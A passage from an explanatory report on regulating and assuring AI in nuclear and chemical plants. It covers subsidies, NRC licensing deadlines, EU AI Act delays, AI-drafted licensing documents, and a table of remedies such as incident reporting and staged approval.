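In the worked example, skipping assurance made the plant's owner $0.9 million a year better off. A regulator could reverse that by requiring the assurance, or by setting the fine for skipping it higher than the amount the owner saves. But rules can also make the problem worse, for example by rewarding companies for adopting untested AI or by giving inspectors too little time to study the evidence.

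### Paying for adoption or for testing

Suppose a government pays the owner $0.5 million a year to use AI. Deploying without assurance is then worth $2.4 million a year to the owner and deploying with assurance $1.5 million, so the owner still skips assurance. If the government pays for assurance instead, the owner will choose it once the payment passes $0.9 million a year. That would be good value, because society is $4 million a year better off with assured AI than with unassured AI.

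Japan's subsidy for the Yokkaichi trial encouraged both adoption and testing. According to Yokogawa, the trial was part of an industrial-safety programme that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised to demonstrate new technology. The project covered the simulator and hand-entry stages described earlier as well as the live run.

Managers from Yokogawa and the plant's owner had also served together on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines for evaluating the reliability of AI in plant safety. The project therefore had people who could recognize good evidence, although they were judging their own companies' work. Governments can also use subsidies to get information published for other plants. If the ministry had made its money conditional on publishing the number of interventions and interlock trips, other plants could have used those figures to judge similar controllers.

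The US government is spending $60 million on PROMETHEUS, the project to use AI to speed up nuclear construction, licensing and operation, and industry partners have committed more than $200 million in cost share, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The effect on assurance will depend on how much of this money pays for testing, and the article gives no breakdown.

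### Deadlines for the regulator

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most a year to decide on an application to keep an existing one running. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants, so the NRC receives no income for hours of review beyond the cap.

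The order's case for speed is serious. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The regulator also charges by the hour, so slower reviews bring in more fees. When Trump signed the order, the chief executive of Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, complained that companies were answering "silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

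The NRC can meet a deadline for a decision by refusing the application. If it routinely refused applications with thin evidence, a deadline could encourage companies to gather their evidence first. But the order also requires rules that let a "reasonably diligent applicant" complete the process successfully in the time allowed, and under it the time limit should pause only when the applicant is at fault. Suppose a company wants a learned controller to replace most of a small reactor's control-room staff. Nobody knows how to estimate the controller's probability of failure, which is neither the applicant's fault nor the NRC's, so the time limit would not pause. Testing during the review would not help much, because 18 months without a dangerous failure would show only that the rate is probably below two a year.

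The NRC has become faster. POWER Magazine reports that in the year after the order, the agency renewed 18 operating licences and finished one renewal review, for the Robinson plant, in a record time of under 12 months. Fast reviews may still be good, but it will be hard to tell from the plants' safety records whether the deadlines have weakened them, because a bad review might not cause an accident for decades.

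The NRC, whose staff do the reviews, is losing people faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts in the 2027 budget, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. The order does allow the teams that license new reactors to grow.

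A rule published in November 2026 would also reduce outside scrutiny. The NRC would no longer have to send licence renewal applications to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that has advised on reactor safety since 1957. The committee would also lose its power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, which should include a learned controller in a new reactor design. But an existing plant would probably add one by amending its licence, and the rule also removes the language on referring amendments to the committee. The commissioners could still ask for its advice.

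Members of the public can challenge a licence at a hearing. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that hearing officers must meet strict deadlines in cases announced from 3 December 2026. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers. The NRC's largest change is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which was a proposal as of July, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

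### Evidence from applicants and other agencies

Regulators always depend on the applicant for most of their evidence, because the applicant designed the plant, so they need to be able to check it. The NRC is now testing how much an applicant can write. Fermi America, which wants to build four reactors in Texas to power an AI campus, prepared the draft environmental impact statement for its own project under the NRC's supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NRC draft review favors Fermi America's Texas AP1000 license* (2026) reports that NRC staff still did their own environmental review and that the agency takes responsibility for the statement's content. The environmental review is separate from the safety review.

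Evidence can also come from another agency. The Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise certain reactors without direct NRC involvement. If a company then wants to sell the same design commercially, the executive order directs the NRC to look only at new risks, not those the departments have already dealt with. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse the departments' analyses and test data. FedScoop reports that opponents feared this would bypass independent review, but that the NRC said it would still do its own review and that safety requirements had not changed. Guidance on using the new route followed on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

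Reusing good test data makes sense, but an AI system's reliability depends on where and how people use it. Suppose engineers watch a demonstration reactor's learned controller around the clock for two years and correct 20 mistakes before anything goes wrong. The Energy Department could reasonably judge that reactor safe. In a commercial reactor with two people on shift, some of those mistakes might have become upsets. The NRC would need to treat the smaller crew as a new risk, even though the reactor and the software are the same.

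### When AI counts as safety-related

Rules are usually stricter for equipment that affects safety, so companies save money if they can classify an AI system as unrelated to safety. For example, a controller that saves steam can look like an efficiency tool, even though it may change how often the protection system has to act.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Suppliers of these components assess their own compliance. The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes electricity supply, which covers nuclear power stations, but not chemical production. AI in a chemical plant would come under the Act mainly through EU laws on products such as pressure equipment.

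None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For safety components of regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. That is a fair reason for delay, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant.

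The new dates give companies an incentive to install AI early. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a company can avoid the duties by installing its AI before December 2027 and describing later changes as minor. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change. If they decide it does, some owners may put off retraining a model that needs it.

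The Omnibus also amended the definition of a "safety component" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) and moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's technical duties apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and machinery law. In exchange, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules, so the protection for machinery will depend on what the Commission writes.

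In March 2026 the US NRC approved Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that applicants propose their own measures of risk and that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is, becomes central to deciding which equipment is safety-related. There is no accepted method for estimating a learned model's failure probability, so an applicant would have to assume one. If the assumed probability is too low, the AI falls outside the safety-related class, and the applicant has little reason to collect the evidence that would prove the assumption wrong.

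A more cautious approach would be to assume that the AI makes its worst credible mistake and calculate whether the other systems could keep the plant safe. If they could, it is reasonable to treat the AI as not safety-related.

### Rules that block useful AI

Strict rules can also lead to deaths. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a runaway explosion, and an AI warning system would prevent half of these explosions. If a rule delays the system for three years while its developers try to prove that it is reliable, the plant's risk of an explosion over that period is 0.15 percentage points higher than it would have been with the system. Across 200 such plants, there is about a one in four chance of at least one explosion that the system would have prevented.

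A sensible rule would require different evidence depending on what the company wants to claim. If the AI's warning is an extra and every existing safeguard stays in place, the company mainly has to show that false alarms won't distract operators. If it wants to remove a safeguard because it has the AI, it needs much stronger evidence.

The UK's nuclear regulator, the ONR, already works roughly this way. It sets goals and leaves the company to show how it meets them. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) quotes the ONR's principle that companies must "demonstrate effective understanding and control of the hazards" through systematic assessment. The company does this in a safety case, which must also show that risks have been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. This approach does not rule out AI, and a company would struggle to justify leaving out a cheap warning system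 that clearly reduced risk. The disadvantage is that the outcome depends on the judgement of individual inspectors, who need to understand learned models well enough to reject a weak argument.

The NRC has mostly decided to rely on its existing rules for AI. On its AI page, updated in November 2026, it now calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", but the work described there includes ordinary machine learning, such as software that sorts event reports. In 2023 and 2024, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though clarification might help in some areas. Relying on existing rules avoids a rigid AI rulebook, but it leaves applicants and reviewers to work out what counts as enough evidence for a learned model.

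The NRC may say more soon. It reorganised its information office in June 2026, put one branch in charge of data analytics and appointed a new chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone. FedScoop reported in September that a revised AI strategy for 2027 and beyond was due within months. Carusone said that when a plant uses AI, the NRC needs to understand what it does, what evidence there is and how it could fail. But most of the changes she described concern how the NRC's own staff use AI.

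Companies that need no nuclear licence have had government guidance since December 2025, when nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The CISA guidance warns that models can drift over time and that AI can lead to staff or software bypassing safety processes. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology* summarises its advice:

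- make sure that staff understand how AI can fail;
- ask whether the process needs AI at all;
- test the model and control changes to it before and during use;
- let operators override it, and give it a safe state to fall back to.

This advice is good and agrees with most of the evidence on monitors, backups and human supervision. But it is only guidance, and the agencies that issued it specialise in security. A chemical plant's operator could follow all of it and still not know how many upsets a year the plant's AI controller may cause.

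### A licence document in one day

AI can also affect safety by writing the documents that regulators use to judge a plant. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, which would normally take a team of people four to six weeks.

The tool, Gordian, comes from a start-up called Everstar. It converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor from the format the department uses for its own approvals to the format the NRC expects, and listed the missing information. An expert then checked the result for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and judged it to be high quality.

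The department argues that licensing involves years of manual review and minor clerical changes, and that software can do much of this work without taking over the engineering. It describes the method as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". The method may also improve safety, since a spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian can find inconsistencies between documents that might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. The department cites a study forecasting that AI could cut drafting and review times by up to 50%. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) forecasts a 65% cut in review time and up to 77% less labour.

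The demonstration was fairly small. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the document was one chapter of an application, and the department's announcement gives neither an error rate nor the time the expert spent checking. According to Nuclear News, the spokesperson blamed discrepancies in the document on the inputs but acknowledged that the tool needed to get better at telling a safety limit from an operating range. Confusing the two is dangerous. At Louisville, the operators' pressure target was 12 psi and the written safety limit was 75 psi. If a document gave 75 psi as the top of the normal range, the sentence would look correct, but the plant could run with no safety margin.

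### Guerra and Khlaaf's objection

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute four months before the demonstration, argue that proposals like this are based on a misunderstanding of licensing, which is meant to make sure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. Engineers gain that understanding by looking for hazards, comparing designs and explaining why the result is safe, and the document records their reasoning. Khlaaf told Weihe in an interview that producing such documents "is a safety process in itself" (*AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*).

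For example, an engineer who has to write the section on loss of cooling will trace where each pump gets its power, and may discover that the backup pump uses the same supply as the main one. If she were only reading a fluent paragraph about the two pumps, she would have no particular reason to check.

Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that review can catch the mistakes, because reviewers can over-rely on AI just as operators can. They cite NASA researchers who found no good evidence that language models can write safety arguments. Those researchers warn that automation changes the human's job in a way that "might set the human up to fail". Guerra and Khlaaf expect that a thorough review would take longer than writing the document without AI.

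This last claim is doubtful for work like the department's. If a team of three takes four weeks, it spends about 480 hours on the document, so a reviewer would have to spend more than two hours on each of the 208 pages to cancel out the time saved. Their evidence about accuracy is also dated. It includes a 2024 test of GPT-4o and a study in which programmers using early-2025 tools worked 19% more slowly.

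The argument about understanding is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. A company could have a perfect document and still have nobody who can explain the plant. The argument applies less to the Gordian demonstration, because Gordian rearranged an existing analysis for a second regulator, and engineers probably learn little from doing that themselves. It applies fully when AI writes the analysis, and the department reports that Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft have already shown AI generating engineering and safety analysis reports.

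### The reply that experts check everything

Supporters reply that people remain responsible. Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, said of AI in general that subject experts are "always validating" its output, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. Reviewers also have days or weeks, so they don't face the time pressure that makes control-room operators a poor backup.

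This is convincing as long as the reviewers could have written the document themselves. Today's experts learned by writing such documents for years. If AI does the writing, the next generation of reviewers will lack that practice.

The NRC also uses AI. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) attributes that claim to the agency's chief data officer, and NRC slides list plans to use AI in licensing and inspections and to test AI agents. The Energy Department plans to have an AI reviewer check documents before companies submit them. If similar models draft a document, check it and help the regulator review it, they could all overlook the same missing hazard. This would be a common-cause failure in the paperwork, and the human reviewers would be the only independent check.

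### An experiment that could settle it

Idaho National Laboratory's slides, NRC's *AI For Permitting*, propose part of a test, in which experts would ask the questions a regulator would ask and measure the tool's error rate. The Energy Department is also developing a scoring system for Gordian. Both would measure the quality of the document, but Guerra and Khlaaf's main objection is about what the engineers know.

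A better experiment would give the same plant designs to two sets of engineering teams. One set writes the safety analysis itself, and the other reviews and corrects a draft by AI. The researchers would hide known mistakes in the designs and source documents, such as a shared power supply or a limit in the wrong units, and then measure three things:

- how many of the serious mistakes remain in the finished documents;
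- how many hours each team spends, including checking and answering the regulator's questions;
- how well the engineers can explain, a month later and without the document, what the plant would do in a fault that the document doesn't cover.

If one group of teams missed 10% of the planted mistakes and the other missed 20%, the experiment would need about 200 planted mistakes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers should spread the mistakes over many teams so that one careless team can't determine the result.

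If the teams with AI leave no more mistakes and explain the plant equally well, Guerra and Khlaaf are wrong about that kind of document. If the documents are equally good but the engineers with AI explain the plant less well, Guerra and Khlaaf are right, and scoring only the documents would have missed the difference. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is safest for engineers to write the hazard analysis and for AI to convert formats, check cross-references and look for gaps.

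### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals for better assurance changes a different incentive.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent assessment** | Buyers and regulators can tell careful vendors from careless ones | The assessor may depend on the vendor for work |
| **Incident reporting** | One plant's near miss becomes evidence for all of them | Companies that report honestly can look worse than those that don't |
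| **Staged approval** | A company has to produce evidence before it can earn more from its AI | Early stages may contain no rare faults |
| **Supplier liability** | The vendor loses money when its AI fails | A small vendor can't pay for a large accident |
| **Regulator capacity** | Weak evidence is more likely to lead to a refusal | It costs public money, and experts are scarce |

Independent assessment works best if the regulator chooses the assessor and the company pays into a common fund. The assessor then doesn't depend on the company for work, which would avoid the conflict of interest at Boeing.

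Incident reporting costs little and could provide evidence much sooner than accidents would. At the added risk in the worked example, the 94 US reactors would have one extra accident about every 106 years. If there are 100 near misses for every accident, the fleet would have almost one extra near miss a year. Regulators would have to count needless interventions and overridden advice as well as equipment damage, and promise not to punish companies for what they report.

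Under staged approval, a company might first run its AI without letting it act, then let operators approve each action, then give it control within limits, and only later reduce the number of staff. The company gets some of the benefit at each stage, so it has less reason to resent the wait. But each stage should end when the company has produced specific evidence, including tests with deliberate faults. If a stage ends after a fixed time, the company can pass just because nothing unusual happened during it.

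Supplier liability does little to prevent catastrophic accidents. A vendor worth $10 million that adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident faces an expected loss of only $1,000 a year, because it can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm the accident does. In most countries, nuclear law would also have to change before the public could claim compensation from a vendor. Liability for ordinary losses is more promising. A plant can already contract for the vendor to pay for outages that its AI causes, and at about $810,000 a day for a large reactor, a few outages would matter to any vendor. But such a contract does little about rare faults, and neither does the owner's own fear of outages.

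All of these depend on a regulator with enough capable staff to choose the assessors, read the incident reports and decide whether a company may move to the next stage. Experienced staff also make flexible rules safe, because they can approve a useful warning system on modest evidence and still refuse a controller whose safety case is weak. An agency that is losing its senior people while its deadlines get shorter will find all of this work harder.
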